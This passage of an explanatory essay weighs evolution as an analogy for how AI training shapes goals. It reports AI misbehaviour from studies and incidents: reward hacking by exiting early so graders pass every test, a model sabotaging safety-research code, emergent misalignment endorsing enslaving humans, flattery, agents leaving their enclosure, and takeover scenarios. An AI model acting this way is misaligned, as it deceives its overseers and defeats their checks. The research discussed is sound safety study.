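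$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}\ \text{operations per second, for a year}$$

Shulman and Bostrom's estimates ranged from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons had to be. The fastest computer of the time reached $10^{16}$. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by leaving out evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would save 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

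In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar figure in a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. She compared the computation needed to train it with several biological quantities, or anchors. Epoch AI defines her evolution anchor as all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, roughly $10^4$ operations a second, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at once. A billion years is on the order of $10^{16}$ seconds, so

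$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

Cotra treated this as an upper bound and thought the real requirement was probably many orders of magnitude lower. Nuño Sempere replied that the total may be too low even as an estimate of the computation in evolution, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that GPT-3, the most advanced model when she wrote, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. It cites Epoch AI's finding that the computation available for training the largest models had been growing about 3.6-fold a year. Six years of that growth would bring a training run to about $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Better algorithms have also made each operation about three times as useful every year, so a 2026 model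 would be worth about $10^{29}$ operations by 2020 standards, still about a trillion times less than the anchor.

The anchor has held up as an upper bound, but it was far too loose to help predict dates. Cotra's central forecast, for the 2050s, now looks much too late, mainly because she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the true figure was closer to 200%. The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. According to the same retrospective, her forecast would barely have changed if she had used only the anchor based on a single human brain planning over hours or days.

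Modern models also had an advantage over evolution because they learn from text written by people, whom evolution had already produced. The relatively small amount of compute they use is therefore poor evidence of how little a process would need to reach general intelligence from scratch.

### Which stage of AI development is evolution?

The answer depends on how one matches natural selection and learning within a lifetime to the stages of building an AI system. People have matched them in at least three ways.

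| Biology | If all training is evolution | If programming is evolution | If pretraining is evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing the training code | Learning to predict human text |
| Learning in a lifetime | What the trained model works out while it runs | Gradient descent | Later training by reward |

The choice also matters for the use of evolution as a warning about the goals of trained AI.

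*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) argues against the first version and prefers the second. In Byrnes's version, the genome corresponds to code that people write, which he calls "intelligent design, not evolution!" He disputes a prediction that combines three claims: an automated search finds the AI's inner algorithm, the search does most of the real design work, and the finished algorithm is intelligent by itself, without the search running alongside it. He accepts any two of these together. For example, people may well use automated search to tune the settings of a learning algorithm they designed.

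Precedent supports Byrnes's view. Engineers who wanted flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding generations of machines. People also wrote the learning algorithms that researchers use, including gradient descent. Byrnes thinks this makes sense because automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as one that recognises a truck in a photograph. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but rest on a few simple principles, so they suit human designers.

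Simulated evolution would be far too slow if each trial had to start from scratch. A child takes years to build up common sense. Even if a simulated learner needed only a month, a decade of consecutive trials would give 120 results, and the programmers would surely inspect each one and fix the code themselves instead of waiting for random changes to improve it.

Critics replied that flight is a poor precedent for machine learning because the field already depends on enormous automated searches. Some also pointed to research on evolving the learning algorithms themselves. In 2021, for example, a search by Co-Reyes and colleagues rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses later predictions to correct earlier ones. Byrnes answered that the search had supplied one formula for a program that people had otherwise written, and that the researchers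 had deliberately enabled it to find known methods. Jeff Clune's more ambitious proposal for "AI-generating algorithms" would have an open-ended process invent architectures, learning rules and ever harder training environments together, much as life on Earth keeps creating new niches. That would be evolution in Byrnes's sense, but nobody has yet produced a leading general model that way.

A better objection comes from language models. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Gradient descent, not a programmer, produced this ability as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers still debate how it works. Byrnes had considered the possibility of a system that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can extend it indefinitely by itself. He called this probably the weakest link in that part of his argument, and conceded that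 if it happened, the evolution analogy might be fine. He doubted it would, because the more a model knows at the start, the less its training rewards it for learning anything new.

GPT-6 Astra makes that doubt look weaker, since it learned the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games as it played. Byrnes could still reply that these games are short. He was thinking of someone who learns linear algebra and then builds on it for years, which he doubts a model can do without changing its weights. People do design the learning algorithm, as Byrnes says, but training has also produced a second way of learning that nobody designed, and we don't yet know how far it extends.

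### Karpathy's zebra and his ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, gives the third answer in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a response to *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, wants systems that learn from their own experience from the beginning, as he thinks animals do. Karpathy notes that people usually offer two proofs that this can work, AlphaZero and animals. He considers Go far too simple and closed for AlphaZero to show much about the real world.

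Karpathy doubts that animals learn from scratch. A baby zebra can run around the savannah after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It could not do this if it began by moving its muscles at random, the way an untrained reinforcement-learning program begins with random actions. He concludes that evolution has given its brain a powerful starting point, encoded in its DNA. He thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and the rest is fine adjustment of something that already works.

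An artificial network with billions of weights also needs a starting point. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it provides one. "We are not going to re-run evolution," he writes, but we can train a network to predict the many documents on the internet, which gives later reinforcement learning something to build on.

Since the process differs, so does the result. Karpathy says that today's researchers are not building animals but summoning ghosts, each "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". Further training might make the ghosts more like animals. Or they might stay permanently different and still change the world, as planes did without becoming birds. He puts his own uncertainty at tens of per cent, and still recommends borrowing ideas from animals, such as curiosity and play. (He later placed both kinds of mind in a larger space of possible minds.)

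In a second interview, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. The human genome's size supports his objection, because it is too small to list the strengths of the brain's synapses. Its roughly 3 billion letters, at two bits each, make about 750 megabytes. Byrnes puts the number of synapses in the neocortex alone at more than 100 trillion, so the genome has less than one bit for every 16,000 of them. Pretraining, by contrast, sets all of a model's weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights would fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 400 times the size of the genome.

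Karpathy agreed that the genome must work by some dramatic compression and include learning algorithms. He said that during pretraining, a model both picks up facts and develops general procedures, such as learning from examples in its prompt. He suspects that the facts hold models back, and would like to remove most of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

A newborn zebra's ability to run is good evidence that an animal's brain doesn't start out blank. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because running is a specific skill and humans, the most generally intelligent animals, are nearly helpless at birth. Karpathy could reply that human babies may simply be born at an earlier stage of maturation, but maturation alone doesn't explain how people come to know chemistry. Comparing language models to ghosts is useful mainly for discouraging people from assuming that what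 is true of animals is true of the models. It gives little help in predicting what the models will do instead, because ghosts have no known properties to reason from.

### Sutton's squirrel

Sutton thinks the field should pay more attention to what people share with other animals. If researchers understood a squirrel, he told Patel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and language is only a thin layer on top. He says animals learn by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, without being given examples of the correct action: "Squirrels don't go to school." Karpathy agrees, and can think of hardly any case in which one animal directly controls another's movements to teach it, except perhaps a parent guiding a child's hand with a spoon.

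Patel gave the example of seal hunting in the Arctic. No individual could work out all the steps alone, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. It is a small addition if the goal is to understand squirrels, but it may be most of the reason that humans, unlike squirrels, build laboratories. Imitation is also the part of human learning that pretraining most resembles.

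Sutton's main complaint about language models is that they learn what a person would say instead of what will happen. He argues that they have no goal in the world and that unexpected events don't change them. This describes pretraining fairly but fits later training less well, since reinforcement learning rewards results. Astra also changed its plans when something unexpected happened in a game, but those lessons were stored in its working record, not its weights, and would be lost with the record. By contrast, a squirrel that finds a new source of nuts still remembers it the next day.

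Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he observed that methods which improve with more computation keep overtaking methods that rely on human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he describes language models as both a positive and a negative example, because they made vast amounts of computation useful but learn from a finite supply of human text, and the world is far bigger than anything people have written about it. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

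So far the practical evidence favours Karpathy. Dreamer learned Minecraft from its own experience, as Sutton recommends, but it rarely found a diamond even with milestones to guide it. The most general systems today all started from human text. Sutton could still be right, because he is predicting what will win in the end. AlphaZero, for example, overtook a version of AlphaGo that had started from human games.

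The two men also disagree less than their animal analogies suggest. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that he objects to people who want prior knowledge to replace learning. He also doesn't expect every future robot to start from nothing, because once one agent has learned something, its owners can copy it and let the copies continue from there. In this respect, his ideal machine would differ from a squirrel, whose offspring inherit its genes but not what it learned about its patch of forest.

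## Evolution as a warning about the goals of trained AI

Squirrels also appear in a more worrying argument from evolution. A squirrel hides nuts in autumn and eats them in winter, which helps it live long enough to mate in spring. It just wants to hide nuts. It surely doesn't know that hoarding helps it pass on its genes, and it may not even know that the nuts will feed it later. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that squirrels born with a slight urge to hoard survived more winters, so the urge spread without any squirrel understanding it. The urge doesn't even work very well, since the few studies of the subject suggest that squirrels fail to recover at least 70% of the nuts they hide.

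Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI system may acquire its goals in a similar way, and end up wanting something that merely went along with good results in training. Humans are the more important example, because people can understand what natural selection favoured and mostly ignore it. The argument runs:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on their genes, counting the copies that relatives pass on.
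2. It produced humans, who can plan but rarely aim at this fitness. Many of them use contraception.
3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection, since both keep whatever works without anyone choosing how it works inside.
4. A trained AI system may therefore not pursue what its developers trained it for.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that do well in training. If the network it finds is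 also an optimizer, the two may have different objectives. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". In the comparison with evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer and a human brain is a mesa-optimizer.

They also distinguish two ways developers can fail to get what they want. Outer alignment fails when the training objective differs from what the developers intended, for example when a reward for pleasing users produces flattery. Inner alignment fails when the network pursues something other than the training objective. Human indifference to fitness is meant to illustrate an inner failure.

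In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they don't expect the comparison to live up to "intense scrutiny" and call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". One case is enough for an existence proof, so the human example is good support for a conclusion only about what "may" happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter offers evolution as a caution against the intuition that developers who keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way will end up with friendly AIs. The book also makes a far stronger claim, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

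One species' use of contraception isn't enough to support that conclusion, and the book adds other premises. It argues that developers will have trouble spotting and correcting unintended goals, and that some of these goals will show up only after an AI has reflected on what it wants or built new AIs. Human extinction would then be a side effect of an AI pursuing a goal unrelated to people. A critic can reject one of these premises and still accept the weak conclusion.

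Soares gave a short version of the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. When food was scarce, people who enjoyed sweet and fatty things ate healthily. Once technology gave people new options, such as Oreos and Doritos, a small gap between what they wanted and what was good for them became a big one. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way. This version includes a cause, which Reid's argument about the planets lacked. A substitute goal works well as long as there are few ways to achieve it without also achieving the real one, and greater ability creates more such ways. That could happen to any capable system with a substitute goal, whether or not it evolved.

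### Does natural selection have a goal?

Evolution is not a person and doesn't aim at anything. Fitness is a number that biologists work out from how well organisms reproduce, and the traits that raise it keep changing. For example, soot from factories darkened the trees in parts of England, and birds then found pale peppered moths more easily than dark ones. Suppose half the moths are dark, and each dark moth leaves 1.2 surviving offspring for every one that a pale moth leaves. If offspring simply take after their parents, then after ten generations the ratio of dark moths to pale ones is

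$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

so about 86% of the moths are dark. If the air then clears and the advantage reverses, another ten generations bring the moths back to half and half. Selection favoured the fitter moths in all twenty generations, yet it pushed the species in two opposite directions.

It may therefore be more accurate to say that selection favoured particular traits in particular times and places. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia, applies this to humans. Simplicia says that people naturally describe a farmer as breeding cows for milk, although they could just as well say he breeds them for fitness. Described in the same way, natural selection bred humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. People still want most of these things, so on this description selection produced roughly what it selected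 for.

Defenders of the analogy reply that gradient descent has no goals either. It only needs a criterion that some networks meet better than others, and reproduction is such a criterion for organisms. The criterion can also stay fixed while the useful traits change. A Go program might need a new tactic once its opponents learn to counter the old one, but the reward is always for winning.

Simplicia thinks aliens who studied early humans could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. Perhaps developers can likewise predict what a model will care about by looking closely at the behaviour they rewarded. But predictable goals can still be unsafe. If developers mostly rewarded the model for pleasing people, they should expect it to want to please people, which isn't always the same as helping them.

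A related objection is that selection favours inherited traits that spread through descendants. Some versions of the argument say instead that it favours making as many copies of a DNA molecule as possible. If it did, cells would carry piles of spare DNA, but human red blood cells get rid of theirs. The objection weakens Doomimir's prediction that people who moved their minds onto computers would break completely with fitness by abandoning DNA, since they might still pass on their traits. It doesn't affect the contraception example, because a couple without children passes on neither traits nor DNA, except through relatives.

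### Are people failing by this standard?

There are more than eight billion people, so by one measure humans have been extremely good at passing on their genes. Most people also have or want children. In a 2022 survey, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. People also limited their families long before modern contraception. Some hunter-gatherer parents killed or neglected infants they could not raise, so a desire for sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children. On this account, contraception only made it easier for people to limit their families, as they had always done.

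Contraception is much easier than infanticide, though, because it prevents a long and dangerous pregnancy, so the two are poor substitutes. Sperm banks are even harder for the critics to explain. Some serial donors have hundreds of children with very little effort or expense. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would donate as often as he could, but hardly any men do, even among those who understand evolution well. A man who has two children when he could easily have had two hundred has only 1% as many as he could have had.

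The two sides use different baselines. Humans reproduce far more than they would if their desires were random, but far less than they would if they cared only about reproducing. Both comparisons matter for AI, because developers would welcome a system that looked after people as reliably as most parents look after their children, but would be alarmed by one that passed up 99% of the good it could easily do in favor of something it preferred.

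### What selection and training adjust

Natural selection shapes brains only indirectly, by changing the genome. The genome is far too small to specify a brain's connections, and it's hard to see how genes could encode a desire for inclusive genetic fitness, a concept biologists worked out only in the twentieth century. So the fact that people lack this desire is weak evidence about the goals that training would give an AI, because training adjusts every weight in the network directly.

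Training can also be far more detailed than selection. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia points out that selection only determines which genes spread, whereas developers can give a network billions of examples of the output they want. She can't imagine anyone breeding an animal to speak perfect English, but language models learned to write it.

Evolution and AI training also differ in the order of events. Squirrels had to survive the winter before any animal could understand what winter was, so they evolved an urge to hoard instead of the ability to plan for it. People evolved a taste for sugar long before they knew anything about nutrition. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "helpful" and "honest" during pretraining, before developers start to reward its behaviour. In principle, the later training can attach the model's motives to concepts it already has.

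But a system can have a concept without being motivated by it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, notes that a system can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. The rewards may also fail to pick out the right concept. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* observes that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" can fit the same training data equally well.

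*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* accepts that selection shapes a small genome while training shapes the whole network, and argues that this makes friendly AI less likely. A few genes cannot encode a complete guide to lying, so the simplest way for selection to produce people who looked like good friends was often to produce people who were good friends. A trained network can hold an enormous number of separate conversational habits, so gradient descent can more easily make an AI look friendly without making it friendly.

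This is a reasonable worry, but it is no longer an argument from analogy, because the reason for expecting AI goals to go wrong is now a difference between training and evolution rather than a similarity. The worry depends on how strongly gradient descent is biased toward simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that it has some such bias, and Simplicia thinks the bias explains why networks can handle new inputs at all. Researchers can study how strong it is in networks, without reference to friendship among early humans.

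### The sharp left turn

Soares uses the phrase "sharp left turn" for the point when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and the methods that kept its goals in line stop working. The model is human history, in which our ancestors' abilities grew slowly for millions of years. Then, with little change in their genes, people went from stone tools to farming and eventually to rockets, and they also invented contraception.

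Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this jump had a cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Only the genome carries over, and it changes very slowly. Then humans developed culture, and each generation began to pass on part of what it had learned. Pope makes a rough estimate of the effect. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, then each person makes

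$$2 \times 20 \times (3.15 \times 10^7) \approx 1.3 \times 10^9$$

adjustments while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution does. On this view, brains did not suddenly become much better. A vast amount of learning had been going to waste, and humans found a way to keep some of it.

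AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run instead of starting billions of small learners and deleting each of them, so they waste far less learning than evolution does. Researchers have tried training one learner inside another, and one such method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner part than in the outer part. Later work found that the method performed about as well with almost all of the inner part removed. Pope says that to repeat the failure seen in evolution, developers would have to choose an obviously dangerous design, in which they built an inner learner whose rewards had nothing to do with human values, gave it a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and left it unsupervised.

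Pope also disputes what the human example shows about goals. Modern people grow up in modern conditions, with new brains learning from new experiences, rather than being trained in the Stone Age and then moved to a modern city. He therefore sees ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs, so the differences between them are little evidence of how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

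Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, either because AI systems do AI research or because they collect their own training data. He expects such progress to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to test along the way.

In the discussion that followed, one reply was that AI systems that improve their successors are doing what culture did for humans. Pope accepts a resemblance, but says that these systems have no equally large store of wasted learning to draw on. His critics answer that a jump smaller than the one in human prehistory could still be far too fast for people to manage. On the separate training runs, they point out that developers keep training new models on new data with new methods, which offers little reassurance if goals depend heavily on such details.

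Another reply concerns the word "no" in Pope's title. If human abilities had grown steadily for millions of years, and people had consciously pursued fitness throughout, pessimists would have had to become less worried. What actually happened must therefore count at least slightly in their favour. The reasoning is correct, but the effect can be tiny. Suppose someone gives a sharp left turn in AI a probability of 50%. Suppose also that the reassuring history had only a 5% chance of occurring, because evolution is so bad at instilling goals, and would have lowered the estimate to 10%. The history that did occur should then raise it to

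$$\frac{0.5 - 0.05 \times 0.1}{0.95} \approx 0.52$$

Pope is therefore wrong if he literally means no evidence, but he may be right that there is very little.

Pope wrote before language models could do much learning while they worked. GPT-6 Astra kept what it learned in each game only as long as its working record lasted, a little like an animal without culture, whose learning is lost when it dies. If such systems start leaving notes for their successors, some of this learning will build up. But they begin with much of what people have written, so they probably have less to gain from notes than early humans had from culture.

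### Dogs and children as alternative comparisons

If evolution differs so much from training, another analogy might fit better. People have suggested selective breeding and learning within a human lifetime.

| Process | Who sets the target | What it adjusts | How finely | What it suggests about a trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Nobody | The genome | A few bits of information per generation | Its goals will be loosely related to the training objective and may separate from it in new conditions |
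| Selective breeding | The breeder | The genome, through the choice of parents | Coarsely, from traits that already vary | It will mostly have the traits people selected, with side effects nobody was checking for |
| Learning in one life | The brain's inborn rewards, along with parents and teachers | Connections between neurons | Very finely, all the time | Its values will be recognisably related to what earned rewards, but hard to predict in detail |
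| Training a language model | The developers | Every weight in the network | Very finely, with each batch of examples | |

Someone chooses the target in breeding and training, unlike in natural selection. The results with dogs are fairly encouraging. People bred them to live with humans, and dogs of most breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia expects that if people also bred dogs for intelligence, the dogs would stay approximately loyal as they became smarter than us.

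Doomimir answers with cases where breeding went wrong. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations hoped to get insects that bred less, but got insects that ate larvae. Breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia replies that these breeders hadn't thought carefully enough about what they were selecting. The hen case supports her, since the geneticist William Muir later avoided the problem by selecting whole cages of hens instead of individuals. But Muir knew about the bullying, and a trait can also escape notice altogether. For example, a tiger's coat looks bright orange to us but hides it from deer, which see orange poorly. A developer may similarly be unable to see some feature of a model.

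Dogs also never had the chance to take over from their breeders, so we can learn little from their good behaviour about what a far more powerful system would do. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, makes a related distinction between domestication and competition in the wild. It argues that market competition is unlikely to favour selfish AI systems as long as people plan the selection. But it also warns that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they ended up "going feral" and reproducing without human supervision.

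Learning within a human life works more like AI training than evolution does. A child's brain and a neural network both learn by prediction and reward, through many small changes to connections. Pope considers this learning a better guide than evolution, though he adds that being better than evolution is a very low standard. Parents cannot switch off the inborn rewards that can make cruelty and cheating feel good, whereas developers can choose which behaviour to reward. But children also inherit social instincts that a network doesn't have, so a teaching method that works on children might work only because of those instincts.

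### The argument without evolution

The weak conclusion holds without any of these sources. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The developers give it a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. During training, the agent would earn the same rewards if the developers rewarded it for reaching something red instead.

| Situation | Reward for reaching a door | Reward for reaching something red |
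|---|---|---|
| Training: agent reaches a red door | 1 | 1 |
| Later: agent reaches a blue door | 1 | 0 |
| Later: agent reaches a red object that isn't a door | 0 | 1 |

More practice in the same mazes can't separate the two rules, because both always earn the same rewards. When the agent meets blue doors, it may go to them, or it may skilfully seek out red objects instead. Which it does depends on the kinds of rule its network learns most easily. In general, good performance in training isn't enough to predict what a system will do in new conditions.

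In a similar case, researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Critics of the evolution argument note that the mouse kept doing what had earned it rewards, and that someone who knew its training could have guessed it would. They are right, but to predict this, the developers would have had to notice that the cheese was always in the same place during training.

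The doubt applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones, because a network can also learn the intended rule. *The Standard Analogy* cites a network trained to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock. Researchers examined its weights and confirmed that it had learned a real method for this addition. For large models, the disagreement is about how often training produces the intended rule and how much a small error would matter. Doomimir thinks a good future may require specifying an AI's goals to 100 bits, which would make the target one possibility in $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Simplicia suspects that the target is much larger and that approximately right goals would preserve much of what people care about.

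In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares predicts more specifically that AIs will care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways", much as people like ice cream when it is frozen but not when it has melted. Experiments on language models can test this prediction.

### How trained models have generalised

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model agree with users far too readily. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. If the ratings did favour flattery, the model learned what its training rewarded, and the mistake was in the reward. In that case, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* is wrong to treat such flattery as an impulse like the squirrel's. The episode would then support the critics' claim that a model's behaviour follows what developers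 actually reinforce. It would also show that a large company can reinforce the wrong thing by accident.

Jan Betley and colleagues got a stranger result in 2025. They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user, then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when they changed the training examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the assistant's code was the same.

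This favours the pessimists in one respect, because narrow training changed the model's behaviour in areas the training never touched. But the change does not look much like Soares's frozen ice cream. The model behaved, some of the time, like a villain of a kind common in human writing, and didn't acquire an odd preference for some detail of insecure code. The comparison with the security class suggests that it had responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's character. Squirrels and taste buds offer no parallel, since such a response depends on concepts the model had already learned from people.

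In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported an experiment closer to ordinary training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a program can exit early so that the grader records every test as passed. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

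Standard safety training then made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that unintended goals can be hard to spot, because someone who ran only the chat tests would have judged the model safe.

The same experiment gives less support to their premise that such goals are hard to correct. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This simple change again worked by changing what cheating meant in that situation. However, it did not remove the problem completely, and the researchers could apply it because they knew about the cheating. They had also made cheating more likely by the tasks they chose and the information they gave the model.

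Critics of the strong conclusion also point out that millions of people talk to AI systems every day in situations that training never covered, and that the systems rarely show any sign of wanting to harm them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly conversation is weak evidence about a model's motives, since developers trained the model to imitate people and to be a likeable product. Anthropic's result gives their reply some support, because good behaviour in chat did not carry over to work as an agent.

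Cases outside planned experiments are harder to interpret. The OpenAI agents that got out of their enclosure in July 2026 did something more serious than give a bad answer to a test question. But an agent might leave its enclosure either because training gave it a goal nobody intended, as the evolution argument predicts, or because it pursued its assigned task with too little regard for limits. The second would be a failure to teach the agent which methods were off limits, which better training might fix.

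## AI as a mind from another world

People may call an AI system alien when they can't tell what goals it picked up in training. The word can mean that the system works unlike a human mind, that its goals are unknown, or that it is a newcomer powerful enough to overwhelm us. Any of these can be true without the others. Stockfish works very differently from a human chess player, but everyone knows its goal and nobody expects it to overwhelm us. A swindler has hidden motives but an ordinary human brain. The Spanish soldiers who landed in Mexico in 1519 were as human as the Aztecs and made little secret of wanting gold, yet the Aztec empire fell in a little over two years.

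A few months after the release of ChatGPT, the neural network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski wrote that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" that could talk to us in an eerily human way. He then asked what the nature of this intelligence is if it isn't human, which is a question about how the system works and implies no threat (both quoted in Mitchell, 2024, *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*).

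The Institute for Law & AI lists "Alien (shoggoth)" among its analogies for AI. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*. In December 2022, a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew GPT-3 as a shoggoth, then drew it again with a small smiley face as a mask to represent the model after training on human preferences. Tetraspace later told The New York Times that the shoggoth stood for something that thinks in a way people don't understand, and that Lovecraft's monsters are dangerous because they are indifferent to us.

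The mask fits some results, such as Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, in which safety training improved a model's behaviour in chat but not as an agent. The drawing is less apt in suggesting that a single creature with its own wishes sits behind the mask, because a model fresh from pretraining will continue a text in the voice of a nurse or a murderer, and neither voice is obviously the real one. Lovecraft's own shoggoths are a closer match. Their masters created them as labourers, and after they rebelled, their only voice was an imitation of their masters'.

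Comparisons with colonisation are about power. Stephen Hawking warned in 2010 that a visit from aliens might go as badly for us as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used Cortés and Pizarro to argue that a small force with better technology and experience can take over a far larger society. Cortés started with about 500 men, but he had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the Aztec capital's population. An AI might recruit human allies too, by persuasion or payment. It would not automatically bring a disease with it, although it could help someone make a pathogen. The Spaniards also arrived from outside with their abilities already developed, whereas developers build an AI system, run it on their own computers and can test it before release.

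### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman introduced the phrase "the space of possible minds" in 1984. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) explains that this space includes the minds of animals on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Sloman concluded that "we must abandon the idea that there is one major boundary" between things with minds and things without them (quoted in Mind Matters), and he thought there were many divisions instead.

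*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software, which makes the number of possible minds infinite. The size of this space is little help in predicting what an AI will be like, because developers train their models on human writing rather than picking a mind at random. A random pick would justify the inference people sometimes make, that an AI will almost certainly be very different from us because human minds take up so little of the space.

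It is also unclear what "far from us" means. One could list some features, score each mind on every feature, and add up the differences:

$$d(a,b) = \sum_i w_i\,|a_i - b_i|$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of minds $a$ and $b$ on feature $i$, and $w_i$ is the importance of that feature. The table compares two minds with that of an adult human.

| Feature | Chimpanzee | Language model |
|---|---|---|
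| Has a brain made of living cells | same | different |
| Gets hungry and can be injured | same | different |
| Keeps learning from its own life | same | different |
| Can discuss a tax return | different | same |
| Can translate a poem | different | same |

If every difference counts as 1, the chimpanzee is at distance 2 from us and the model at distance 3. Adding two rows about language would make the model closer than the chimpanzee. The distances depend on which features are listed and how they are weighted, much as Legg and Hutter's ranking of agents depends on the reference machine. Sloman later separated the space of designs from the space of requirements that a design might have to meet. A bird and an aeroplane are far apart as designs, but both meet the requirement of staying in the air.

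Karpathy's November 2025 essay *The space of minds* compares minds by the pressures that shaped them. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world and live among allies and rivals, and failure at almost any task could kill them. He thinks this gave them fear, a drive for status, curiosity and fairly even abilities. Language models first learn to imitate human text. Developers then reward them for solving set problems, which encourages them to guess what is being rewarded. Developers also favour versions that users like, which encourages flattery. Failing at a task such as counting the letters in "strawberry" doesn't kill a model, so its abilities stay uneven. Karpathy calls this commercial rather than biological evolution, and describes language models as humanity's "first contact" with intelligence that isn't animal. He finds the contact confusing because the models, which he had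 earlier called ghosts, have absorbed so much that humans made.

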